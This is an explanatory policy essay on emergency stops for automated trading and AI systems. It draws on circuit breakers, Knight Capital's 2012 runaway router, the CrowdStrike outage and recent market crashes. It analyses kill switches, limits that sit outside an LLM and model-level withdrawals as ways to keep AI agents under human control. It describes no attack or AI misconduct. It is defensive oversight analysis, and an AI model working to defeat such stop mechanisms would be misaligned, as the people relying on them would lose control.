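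The cost of a delay depends on which payments are held. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, holding $1 billion of payments for an hour costs about $5,700 in lost interest. For most bills and salaries, that would be a small price for protection against a malfunction. The cost would be higher for someone buying a house that afternoon, or for a bank that needs the money to make its own payments on time.

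Trading is more sensitive to delay because prices move in the meantime. If a share typically moves by 1 per cent over a trading day of six and a half hours, it moves by about 0.4 per cent in an hour and 0.02 per cent in ten seconds. On an order of $1 million, those moves are about $3,900 and $200. The price is as likely to move in the trader's favour as against it, so the delay adds risk but not a certain loss. A pension fund could tolerate a ten-second delay, but a high-frequency trader probably could not, because it must withdraw an offer within a fraction of a second when the price changes. The market would then lose the buying and selling that such firms provide on ordinary days.

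Delays also add up over a long task. A one-minute hold on every step adds 3 hours and 20 minutes to a 200-step task. If only five of the steps are irreversible and the hold applies only to those, it adds five minutes. This requires someone to sort the steps correctly beforehand, and the Hugging Face attack shows how hard that can be. Reading a file that contains a password is irreversible, for example, even though reading a file looks harmless.

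Some urgent actions should happen without delay. Hugging Face used an AI model to help stop the attack, according to Tom's Hardware, and a compulsory delay on its defences would have helped the attackers. A rule could exempt actions that only reduce an agent's powers, such as cancelling an order or revoking a password. The rule would need to define these actions narrowly, because a faulty agent could also do harm by cancelling things.

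Who could require a delay depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent in a system, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They find that the available controls are further out of any single organisation's reach in each successive situation.

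A bank could impose a delay on its own agents tomorrow. An exchange or a payment network could require one from every member, which would also remove the advantage a firm might gain by skipping it. Nobody could impose a common delay on the open internet, so it would have to come from the institutions that agents need in order to do anything final, such as the banks that move their money.

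## Deciding what stops and what stopping it costs

In a stock market, a trigger can stop one program, one firm, one class of automated orders, one security or the whole market. A narrower stop interrupts fewer people but requires knowing more precisely where the fault is.

### Stopping only the machines

After the 1987 crash, the New York Stock Exchange tried to stop automated orders for index arbitrage, the trade that had carried the selling from Chicago to New York, while other trading continued. According to a staff report of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), the exchange asked its members in January 1988 to keep such trades off its automated order system on days when the Dow moved 75 points. It soon lowered the threshold to 50 points, which was about 2.5 per cent of the index at the time, and in April the SEC approved the restriction as Rule 80A.

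The first version of the rule closed only the automated route. From 1990 the rule covered every index arbitrage order in S&P 500 stocks, however it reached the exchange, but slowed these orders instead of banning them. Once the Dow was down 50 points, an arbitrageur could sell a share only if its price had just risen. If the stock had traded at $50.25 and then at $50.00, the arbitrageur could not sell at $50.00 and had to wait until somebody paid more. When the Dow was up 50 points, an arbitrageur could buy a share only if its price had just fallen. These restrictions became known as the collar.

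Another part, the sidecar, delayed a wider group of orders. When S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, the exchange diverted automated program trades in S&P 500 stocks into a separate file for five minutes. Program trades included any coordinated trade worth at least $1 million in 15 or more stocks. The exchange matched buyers with sellers inside the file and told the dealers responsible for each stock about any surplus. A large surplus would have halted trading in the stock, but that had never happened, even though the exchange used the sidecar 37 times in 1997 alone.

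The staff reviewed four statistical studies of the collar and found little reason to keep it. Overdahl and McMillan estimated that it cut index arbitrage by as much as two-thirds. Share and futures prices still moved together, though more slowly, and the cost of trading hardly changed. Like Goldstein and colleagues, they found that volatility fell slightly after the collar came into force. Two older studies with less data suggested that it rose slightly. The exchange had removed most of the arbitrage it blamed, yet the market behaved much as before, which suggests that the arbitrageurs had mostly been passing on selling that began elsewhere.

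On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 554 points, so it must have crossed the collar's threshold early in the day's decline. The collar did not prevent the two market-wide halts that followed, and the staff concluded that the halts had been unnecessary. Most firms had little trouble executing orders and no need to check one another's credit. Most traders waited during the 30-minute halt. Half of the S&P 500 stocks on the exchange were trading again within two minutes of the reopening, whereas it had taken six minutes for half to start trading at the opening four days earlier.

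By then rising share prices had made 50 points less than 1 per cent of the Dow. The collar took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, more than once per trading day. The exchange switched to a 2 per cent threshold in 1999, which made the collar much rarer. It applied only once in 2004 and 2005 together, but 15 times in 2007 before the exchange abolished it that October. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), the exchange explained that the collar neither reduced nor increased volatility, and that index arbitrage was now only one of many automated strategies. The SEC had already doubted whether it made sense to single out a trade that keeps prices in two markets in line.

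### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its systems bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and in about 45 minutes built up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

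The code, called Power Peg, was part of a router that split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

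In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports three other changes to the exchange's trading rules on the day of the accident. Knight's new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked.

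When the market opened, the flag on new orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It handled 212 customer orders and kept sending more orders because it had no counter to track when those were complete. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and having sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

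Knight had several chances to stop this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router. The firm's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cut-off at the limit could have acted within about a second.

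Staff instead tried to repair the router while it was trading. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The router carried only about 1 per cent of US share trading, so switching it off would have been far less disruptive than shutting down the whole firm. Staff could also have done so without knowing which server was faulty.

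### Why the market's own halts missed it

The market-wide circuit breaker measures a broad index. Knight's purchases and sales across 154 stocks differed by only about $350 million, too little to move the index far.

Circuit breakers for single stocks had existed since 2010. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) describes the original rule, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Trading paused in only five stocks on the day of the accident, according to the Daily Maverick (2012). Yet the SEC found 37 stocks in which Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved more than 10 per cent. Some of these moves were probably too slow to set off a pause. The rule also did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and by 2012 the threshold for most smaller companies was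 30 per cent.

Pausing all 37 stocks would still have left the router trading the other 117. A single-stock pause protects people trading that stock, but it does not disconnect whoever is causing the trouble. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, said the new pauses had helped limit the impact, according to *SEC* (2012), a notice of her statement by the law firm CMS. That may be true for the five stocks, but the pauses could do little for Knight.

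The authorities also undid little of the damage afterwards. The exchange cancelled trades in six stocks, according to Stabroek News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through U.S. stock market*. Shares of Wizzard Software, one of the companies affected that day, had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. Schapiro said in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason for the rest of the market to share the cost of Knight's mistakes. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that investors had put in $400 million to keep the firm in business, in exchange for stock convertible into about 267 million shares, or roughly $1.50 a share.

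### Rules for cutting off a firm

Knight had broken an existing rule, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. A broker must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they appear mistaken or duplicated. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate in March 2012, with an unnoticed drafting error. The people who did the review behind it mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

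Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but largely lets each firm decide how to design them.

European law is more specific. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm in the EU have had to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use, which the regulation calls kill functionality. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges must have their own kill function in case a member can no longer cancel its orders.

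Cancelling waiting orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router kept sending new orders that turned into completed trades. Another part of the same European regulation, which fits the case better, requires firms to count how often an algorithm repeats the same strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must shut itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Knight's loss was caused by a broken counter, and a second one outside the faulty code could have stopped it.

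### Agents with no outside switch

Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes stopped when they added controls outside the LLM. They also checked 15 published academic designs for trading agents for such controls. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM to respond. Seven of the designs come with published code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the LLM.

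These are research designs, and none of the seven code releases includes the part that would send orders to an exchange. A firm using one would have to write that part and could build limits into it. But builders copy these designs, and the most widely used has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

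A limit written into an agent's instructions depends on the model to follow it, and the model may be the component that has failed. One part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received the information. Similarly, an agent that has misread the news may misread an instruction to stop when losses reach 5 per cent. A limit in the software that passes the agent's orders to the market works regardless of how the model interprets the news.

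In the US, brokers supply some of this protection, because the Market Access Rule covers orders from their customers' programs as well as their own. A broker's limits would probably catch an agent that repeated Knight's mistake. They might not catch several hundred agents that each sold an ordinary holding at the same moment, since each order would be within its customer's limit.

### Four levels at which to stop an AI

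AI systems can also be stopped at several levels. A firm can stop one agent. The firm or its supplier can stop every agent the firm runs on a given model. A developer can withdraw a foundation model from all its users, and a government might try to stop every AI system in a sector.

The right level depends on where the fault is. In a hypothetical example, a hundred banks use AI agents to pay invoices. Sixty built their agents on model A, 25 on model B and 15 on model C. An update to model A makes its agents pay some invoices twice.

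| What stops | What it catches | What it misses | Who loses a working system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | That agent's double payments | The bank's other agents and 59 other banks | Almost nobody |
| One bank's deployment | All double payments at that bank | 59 other banks | That bank's customers, for payments that were correct |
| Model A, for all users | All double payments at all 60 banks | Nothing, if the fault is only in model A | Every hospital, school and software company that uses model A |
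| All AI in banking | All double payments at all 60 banks | The same fault in model A outside banking | The 40 banks on models B and C |

When many firms share a model, stopping it firm by firm is slow. Each of the 60 banks has to discover the fault for itself, and those that haven't yet done so keep paying twice. If the developer can withdraw the update, the first bank to notice the fault can protect the other 59 by reporting it, provided the developer believes the report. Restoring the previous version of model A may be enough, and would cost much less than withdrawing the model entirely.

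A model-level stop fails if someone has misjudged the cause. If criminals send forged invoices that fool all three models, withdrawing model A leaves 40 banks still paying the invoices. Agents on different models can also herd when they read the same false information, and only the sector-wide stop would halt them all.

A regulator could also impose a narrower sector-wide stop, similar to Rule 80A, that bars AI agents from making payments or placing orders but still lets them read, calculate and advise. The agents would keep most of their usefulness, but Rule 80A's history suggests two difficulties.

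The exchange could slow index arbitrage only because brokers could apply its definition of the practice to each order. An AI order is much harder to define. If an agent recommends a sale and a trader approves it with one click, a stop on AI orders might or might not cover the sale. The European rule that firms identify the algorithm behind each order would help, but it does not require them to know which foundation model the algorithm uses.

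Stopping only the machines may remove trading that the market needs. The collar removed up to two-thirds of index arbitrage without making shares noticeably more expensive to trade, presumably because other traders kept offering to buy and sell. In May 2010, the automated firms that stopped had been the main buyers of many shares, and prices collapsed. If AI agents come to supply most of the buying in a market, stopping only them could cause the crash the stop is meant to prevent, so it would be safer to stop everyone.

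### What whole-sector stops have cost

Governments and companies have occasionally stopped an entire sector, and once a software supplier disrupted several by accident.

| What stopped | For how long | On what authority | Cost and aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US banks, March 1933 | A week, from 6 March until the first reopenings on 13 March | A proclamation by President Roosevelt under a wartime law of 1917, which Congress confirmed three days later | Several thousand banks did not reopen with the others, and some never did |
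| US stock exchanges, September 2001 | Four trading days | The exchanges' own decision, after talks with the SEC | The Dow fell 7.1 per cent on the day trading resumed |
| Civilian flights in the US, September 2001 | About two days for most airlines | The aviation regulator's control of US airspace | Congress voted airlines $5 billion in compensation |
| Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security software, July 2024 | 78 minutes until the supplier withdrew the faulty update, then days of repairs | None | An estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses at the largest US companies |

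The bank holiday of 1933 stopped a feedback spiral in which depositors were withdrawing their money because others were doing so. Many states had already closed or restricted their banks. Officials used the week to decide which banks were sound enough to open. By the end of March, people had put back about two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn in the panic. The Dow rose 15 per cent on 15 March, the first day of share trading after the holiday. The cost of the holiday is hard to estimate in dollars. Shops and towns issued their own paper money because customers had run out of cash, but many customers would have run out anyway if the panic had continued.

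The cost of closing the stock exchanges after the September 11 attacks in 2001 is no easier to estimate. The attacks had damaged telephone and power lines near Wall Street, which would have kept many firms from trading normally even if the exchanges had been open. Stock prices fell on the day the exchanges reopened, mostly because of the attacks rather than the closure.

The grounding of civilian aircraft on September 11, 2001 is the most useful precedent for a persistent malfunction, because the danger came from hijackers who would not stop on their own. Controllers ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 did so safely. If the controllers had only stopped giving instructions, they would have made matters worse. An aircraft has to land before it can safely stop, and some AI systems also have to reach a safe state first. An agent that stops halfway through moving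 a company's payroll between banks may leave thousands of people unpaid. Its designers need to decide beforehand which tasks it should finish, reverse or hand to a person.

The airlines' $5 billion covered losses from the grounding and further losses up to the end of the year, when many passengers were afraid to fly, so dividing it by two does not give the cost of a day without flights. An AI stop might also cause losses after it ended if customers lost confidence in the systems that had stopped.

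### The stop nobody planned

In her Sintra speech, Breeden cited the CrowdStrike failure as an example of a security update that caused the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. CrowdStrike sells software that protects companies' computers from attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, then crash again whenever they restarted. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often could not receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

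Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows, but airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters depended on some of them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix, which made the $5.4 billion estimate, calculated that health care and banking bore more than half of the loss. The estimate covered only the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total must have been higher.

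Withdrawing a foundation model would cause less physical trouble than the CrowdStrike outage did, since customers' computers would keep working and the developer could switch the model back on remotely. The developer could also warn hospitals first or leave them connected. But it might know as little as CrowdStrike did about what depends on its product. It can see how many requests a customer sends, but can't easily tell whether leaving one unanswered would leave an aircraft without a crew.

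### Who does the work during a stop

How much harm a stop does depends heavily on whether people can do the work in the meantime. During the CrowdStrike failure, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, and doctors in England used paper records and handwritten prescriptions. These fallbacks were slow, but they were possible because people still remembered the older way of working. Share trading has a partial fallback, since a person can enter an order at a screen, but there are too many card payments for people to check them all for fraud. If a bank handles 10 million payments a day and a clerk can check 200, it would need 50,000 clerks. Its realistic choices are to let payments through unchecked, apply a few simple rules or refuse them.

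Even a good fallback leaves a backlog. If people can do a share *c* of the normal work, a stop of *D* days leaves (1 − *c*) × *D* days' work undone. Once the AI system is back, it can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity, a share *s* of a normal day's work, which takes

(1 − *c*) × *D* / *s* days.

A claims department that does 20 per cent of its work by hand during a three-day stop ends with a backlog of 2.4 days' work. With 10 per cent spare capacity, it needs 24 days to clear that backlog. If it had kept enough trained staff to do half the work by hand, it would need 15 days. A designer who counts only the three days underestimates the disruption, and the error will grow each year as the staff who remember the old methods leave.

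Breeden asked whether regulated firms should have stronger ways to recover their core systems. One possibility was for a second institution to take over a disabled bank's basic functions. Her model was Power Banking, which Ukraine's central bank launched in 2022 so that a network of branches with backup power and communications could serve customers during blackouts. She compared the idea with deposit insurance, which lets customers reach their money when a bank fails financially. Other possibilities were completely separate backup systems for key firms and the ability to rebuild core systems quickly on empty machines. She had cyberattacks in mind, but a bank whose AI systems have been switched off would face much the same problem.

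To take over, the second bank would need a recent copy of the first bank's balances, a way to identify its customers and enough cash to pay them. The extra work might be manageable. If one of five equal banks stops and the other four share its customers, each has 25 per cent more customers. If they provide these new customers with only withdrawals, card payments and wages, and these services make up a third of a bank's normal work, the extra load is about 8 per cent.

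The arrangement works only if the second bank's AI systems are still running. They would be if the stop covered only the first bank's deployment, or if it covered a model that the second bank doesn't use. If both banks built their systems on the same foundation model, stopping that model would disable both. If a regulator stops all AI in the sector, no bank has working AI systems to lend, so every bank needs a fallback that doesn't use AI. Regulators could therefore ask each firm whether it has a backup and which model that backup depends on.

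### When a stop pays

A stop has its cost whether or not the alarm is real, but it prevents harm only if it is. Let *C* be the cost of the stop, *L* the loss that a real malfunction would cause, *a* the share of that loss the stop would avert, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. On average the stop prevents *p* × *a* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*a* × *L*)

Suppose that stopping all AI systems in a sector for a day costs $5 billion and, if the alarm is real, averts $40 billion of a $100 billion loss. The stop is then worth its cost if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, only about 8 per cent of a fairly accurate indicator's alarms were real, so an alarm from that indicator alone would not justify this stop.

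The required probability is sensitive to *a*, which depends on how early the stop comes. If the alarm is late and the stop averts only 10 per cent of the loss, the required probability rises to 50 per cent. Exemptions can lower it. Suppose that exempting hospitals' and airlines' systems removes $2 billion of the $5 billion cost but gives up only $2 billion of the $40 billion saving. The required probability then falls to 3/38, or just under 8 per cent.

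A stop that passes this test may still be worse than a narrower one. Suppose withdrawing the suspect model costs $1 billion and averts 25 per cent of the loss.

| Probability that the alarm is real | Net benefit of withdrawing the model | Net benefit of stopping the sector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | −$0.25 billion | −$3.8 billion |
| 8 per cent | $1 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 20 per cent | $4 billion | $3 billion |
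| 30 per cent | $6.5 billion | $7 billion |

At a probability of 20 per cent, stopping the sector is better than doing nothing, but withdrawing the model is better still. Stopping the sector costs another $4 billion and averts another $15 billion of harm, so it becomes the better choice only above 4/15, or about 27 per cent. Each wider stop has to avert enough extra harm to justify its extra cost. The 1997 halts would have failed a test of this kind, because the staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found no sign of an impending breakdown. The halts might also have cost much more if the early close had fallen on a day when many options and futures expired, because some firms could have faced severe losses.

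Whoever controls the switch may face different costs and harms from society as a whole. If the developer bears the whole $1 billion cost of withdrawing its model but only a tenth of the harm the model does, acting on a real alarm saves it $2.5 billion. It would wait until the alarm was 40 per cent likely to be real, although for society 4 per cent is enough. Compensation like that paid to the airlines in 2001 would bring the developer's threshold closer to society's, as would making the developer liable for more of the harm.

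## Making the halt hold everywhere

A stop prevents harm only if the activity actually stops. Stock exchanges can ensure this because a trade happens only when an exchange's matching engine pairs a buy order with a sell order. During a halt, the engine stops pairing orders. A faulty program can keep sending thousands of orders, but none becomes a trade. The exchange doesn't need the program owner's cooperation or even need to know who the owner is.

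An exchange can halt trading only in its own market. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and related options and futures trade on others. A halt on one exchange alone would send sellers to the rest, as happened between New York and Chicago in 1987.

### One signal for every exchange

US exchanges therefore act on a shared signal. According to the MWCB Working Group, a data system that combines prices from all the exchanges calculates the day's three trigger levels before the market opens. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new value for the S&P 500 every second. If the index is down 7 per cent, the system sends out an alert, and each exchange sends a halt message for every stock it lists. In March 2020 these messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on each of the four days.

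Traders can still prepare for the restart. During the halt of 18 March, most exchanges run by Cboe, a large exchange group, accepted cancellations and queued new orders. The New York Stock Exchange also backed up the automatic messages with a conference call between exchanges, regulators and clearing houses. It opened the call before each halt and kept it open until every stock was trading again.

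Some options exchanges reacted slowly to the halt signal, and about 5,000 options trades went through after the four halts had begun. The exchanges later cancelled them under their rules on obvious errors. CME, where the index futures trade, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff heard about each halt on the conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays, which totaled about four minutes, and CME cancelled none of them.

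Few trades slipped through relative to the size of these markets, but a one-minute delay would matter more if a faulty program were trading. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second in 2012, and at that pace 90,000 trades would go through in a minute. Nasdaq's options exchanges have since changed their systems to remove the delay, according to the SEC's order of March 2022.

With a shared signal, an error at the source also reaches everyone. S&P, which publishes the index, calculates it separately in three data centres and compares the results. But S&P ran all three, and the MWCB Working Group called the index a single point of failure. S&P said it planned to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

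### Rehearsing the halt

The operators of the shared data systems test the market-wide halt four times a year. Under the SEC's order, the New York Stock Exchange must take part in all of these tests, and its most important member firms must take part in at least one. Each firm must confirm that it can receive, or at least tried to receive, the halt and restart messages, and that it can send orders normally afterwards. If it could not process a message, it must say which one and, if it knows, why. The exchange's first proposal did not require the exchange itself to take part in the tests or to keep reviewing whether the rule still worked, and the SEC questioned both omissions before approving the final version.

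The tests have found faults that nobody would have noticed by reading one exchange's rules. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse the morning after a 20 per cent fall, which closes the market for the rest of the day, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening. They also learned that one of the data systems would have rejected the official closing prices on the day of such a halt, because it classed them as trades and trading would have stopped. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the first real halts under the current thresholds, and tested it that September.

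People also learned things from real halts that they had not learned from tests. Firms advising the MWCB Working Group recalled some confusion during the first halt because exchanges had different rules for entering and cancelling orders. They said experience had reduced the confusion by the later halts.

### When only the futures stopped

Currency markets have no common halt. Dealers trade pounds in the spot market, on many electronic platforms and directly with one another. CME lists futures on the same exchange rates and has its own automatic pauses. Soon after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar in less than a minute. CME's pauses stopped futures trading while spot trading continued.

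BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) gives the sequence.

| London time | Futures on CME | Spot market |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Open | The pound begins to fall from $1.26 |
| 00:07:15 | Trading pauses for 10 seconds | The pound reaches $1.24, and dealers offer much worse prices |
| 00:07:29 | The price hits its lower limit of about $1.22 and cannot go below it | The pound is on its way to $1.20, which it reaches five seconds later |
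| 00:07:41 | Still at the limit | A trade takes place at $1.1491 |
| 00:09:29 | Trading halts for two minutes | Trading continues, with few orders waiting |
| 00:11:57 | Trading pauses for another 10 seconds | Trading is still difficult |
| About 00:20 | The price settles about 2.2 per cent below its starting level | The same |

About four-fifths of the fall came after CME's first pause. The pause could have contributed because some dealers use futures prices to help set their spot prices, and use futures to protect against losses. A cautious dealer who can do neither will offer worse prices or stop trading. BIS concluded that the futures halts "may have further amplified the dysfunction" in spot trading.

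But it could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the sharp fall just before it. Another strong reason for the pound to keep falling was that banks that had sold currency options needed to sell more pounds as the price dropped. BIS estimated that these banks and their clients might have needed to sell up to £3.5 billion, while only about £2 billion changed hands on the two main platforms in the ten minutes around the crash. The estimated selling pressure levelled off at about the price where the pound stopped falling. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, also lists the futures pause as a possible cause but says its importance is hard to judge.

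Other data from the same night make the link between markets more plausible. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) examined about 30,000 currency derivative trades made directly between firms rather than on an exchange. Dealers cut this trading from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million. That made it harder for traders in the spot market to protect themselves, so they traded less too. The FCA estimated that this feedback made the shortage of buyers and sellers in the spot market 12 per cent worse. The estimate does not cover CME's pause, but it shows how trouble in one market can spread to a connected market and make conditions there worse.

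CME normally handled only about 5 to 10 per cent of trading in the pound, so a pause can disturb a market much larger than the one it covers. Bad trades were also harder to undo, because the market had no common way to decide what the lowest valid price had been. Firms cancelled or repriced some trades by private agreement, but dealers told BIS they feared that agreeing on a lowest price together might break competition rules.

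### How near-complete coverage can backfire

A partial halt can also push sellers into whatever market remains open. Suppose the halted markets normally handle a share *c* of all selling, and a share *d* of the sellers they turn away go elsewhere. Selling in the open markets is then multiplied by

1 + *cd* / (1 − *c*)

If a halt covers half the market and 30 per cent of the halted sellers move to the open half, selling there rises to 1.3 times its normal level. If the halt covers 90 per cent and the same share of sellers move, selling in the remaining tenth rises to 3.7 times normal. The wider halt still reduces total selling further, to 37 per cent of normal rather than 65 per cent. But the last open market, which is probably also the smallest, may collapse under the extra orders, and everyone else may treat its price as new information. A designer who cannot cover every market should therefore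 find out beforehand where the sellers would go.

### Crypto exchanges in October 2025

Crypto exchanges had no common halt when President Trump threatened China with a new 100 per cent tariff on the afternoon of Friday 10 October 2025. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* recounts that Bitcoin fell about 10 per cent within minutes and many smaller currencies lost more than half their value. Many traders had bet with borrowed money. Exchanges automatically close such bets once losses have nearly used up the trader's own money, and these forced sales pushed prices down further, which forced more sales.

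The exchanges closed a record $19 billion of bets, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025). Proof of Talk, a crypto conference organiser, reports that a BIS paper treats this figure as a minimum because exchanges limit how many forced closures they publish each second.

Trading stopped in places, but not according to any plan. Binance's website went down, and customers of Coinbase, Kraken and Robinhood reported that they couldn't trade. The law firm Seward & Kissel points out that each crypto exchange has its own halt system or none, and argues that isolated shutdowns may make a crash worse. Arbitrageurs could no longer move money and orders between exchanges, so the same asset had very different prices on different exchanges.

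The clearest case was USDe, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that USDe fell to around 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at its own prices, so it closed the positions of customers who would have been solvent at other exchanges' prices. It later paid $283 million in compensation for such closures, according to White.

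Exchanges did have one emergency measure, auto-deleveraging. When a losing trader can't pay and the exchange's insurance fund can't cover the shortfall, the exchange closes winning traders' bets so that it owes them no further gains. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) cites an estimate that 95 per cent of trading in perpetual futures, the main type of crypto futures, takes place on exchanges that use a ranked queue to choose whose bets to close.

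*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that one exchange, Hyperliquid, closed $2.1 billion of bets in 12 minutes, which left $304.5 million of unpaid losses, and then took $704.6 million from winning traders. The paper says the amount taken was eight times what was needed, but its figures give about 2.3 times.

Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange but can cause selling on other exchanges. For example, a trader who owns $1 million of bitcoin on one exchange may have bet the same amount against it on another, so that gains on one side cancel losses on the other. If the second exchange closes the bet, the trader bears the full loss from any further fall in the price and has a reason to sell the bitcoin.

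White and FTI Consulting both contrast crypto with stock markets, where halts can interrupt a cascade like this. A common halt would have given traders time to add collateral and exchanges time to correct bad prices. But a halt at the US stock market's 7 per cent threshold would have come too late for many traders. Someone who borrows enough to hold *n* times their own money loses all of it when the price falls by 1/*n*, so anyone holding more than about 14 times their own money has lost it before the price is down 7 per cent. FTI Consulting says some crypto traders were effectively holding 20 to 50 times their own money, so a fall of 2 to 5 per cent was enough to wipe them out. Crypto exchanges would have needed limits on borrowing as well as a halt.

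### Stock trading at night

US stock trading has a similar gap outside regular hours. The market-wide circuit breaker and limit up-limit down operate only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. CME's index futures have their own price limit at night, but the funds that track the same index can keep falling.

This happened several times in March 2020. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a paper by the trading firm Optiver, describes nights when S&P 500 futures reached their limit, then 5 per cent, while a large fund tracking the index kept falling. At times the two prices were more than 2 per cent apart. The fund's share of trading in S&P 500 products rose from about 4 to 20 per cent, as some investors used it in place of the futures. Others could not and had to wait. Each time the limit was lifted, the futures fell to match the fund. Optiver makes its money by trading and so wants markets to stay open, but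 its basic complaint, that two versions of the same investment followed different rules, is fair.

CME raised the overnight limit to 7 per cent in October 2020, which makes the mismatch rarer but does not remove it. Overnight trading is also growing. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that plans to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have announced similar plans. 24X could not start its overnight session until the shared data systems also ran at night. Those systems carry the halt messages, so running them at night would give exchanges a way to stop together, but they would still need a rule for when to stop.

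Optiver wants to extend the market-wide rule to the early morning hours before the opening. Measuring the market's fall is probably the hardest part. Many stocks hardly trade at night, so an index of their latest prices would be badly out of date, as it was in the first minutes of 9 March 2020. The futures trade much more, but the MWCB Working Group rejected single products as triggers because one large order can briefly distort their price. An overnight rule could require the futures and a fund to fall together for a minute or so, which would filter out most such distortions but delay the halt.

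### Who can order a halt

US law also lets officials stop trading. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC three powers.

| What the SEC can do | For how long |
|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | Up to 10 business days |
| Suspend all trading in shares and most other securities, on exchanges and elsewhere | Up to 90 calendar days, and only if the President tells the SEC that he does not disapprove |
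| Change or add to the market's rules in an emergency | Up to 10 business days, or 30 calendar days with an extension |

In September 2008 the SEC used its emergency power to ban investors from short selling the shares of about 800 financial companies, and the ban lasted just under three weeks. That power doesn't cover US government bonds or most futures. The CFTC has its own emergency power over futures and used it in January 1980 to stop grain trading for two days, after the US restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union. Exchanges can also halt trading themselves. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading for eight days when soaring prices threatened to use up the funds that protect it against members' defaults.

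The time limits make these powers easier to use, because officials know that a mistaken halt will soon expire. To extend a halt, they must justify it again.

### Who can order an AI to stop

The European Commission has the strongest power written specifically for AI. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the law's term for foundation models. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

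This power resembles a product recall more than a trading halt. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and examine the model, which suits a dangerous product but not a crash that will be over within an hour. The law sets no procedure for stopping a model within minutes, and the order does not automatically expire after a few days, so an official may hesitate longer before using the power.

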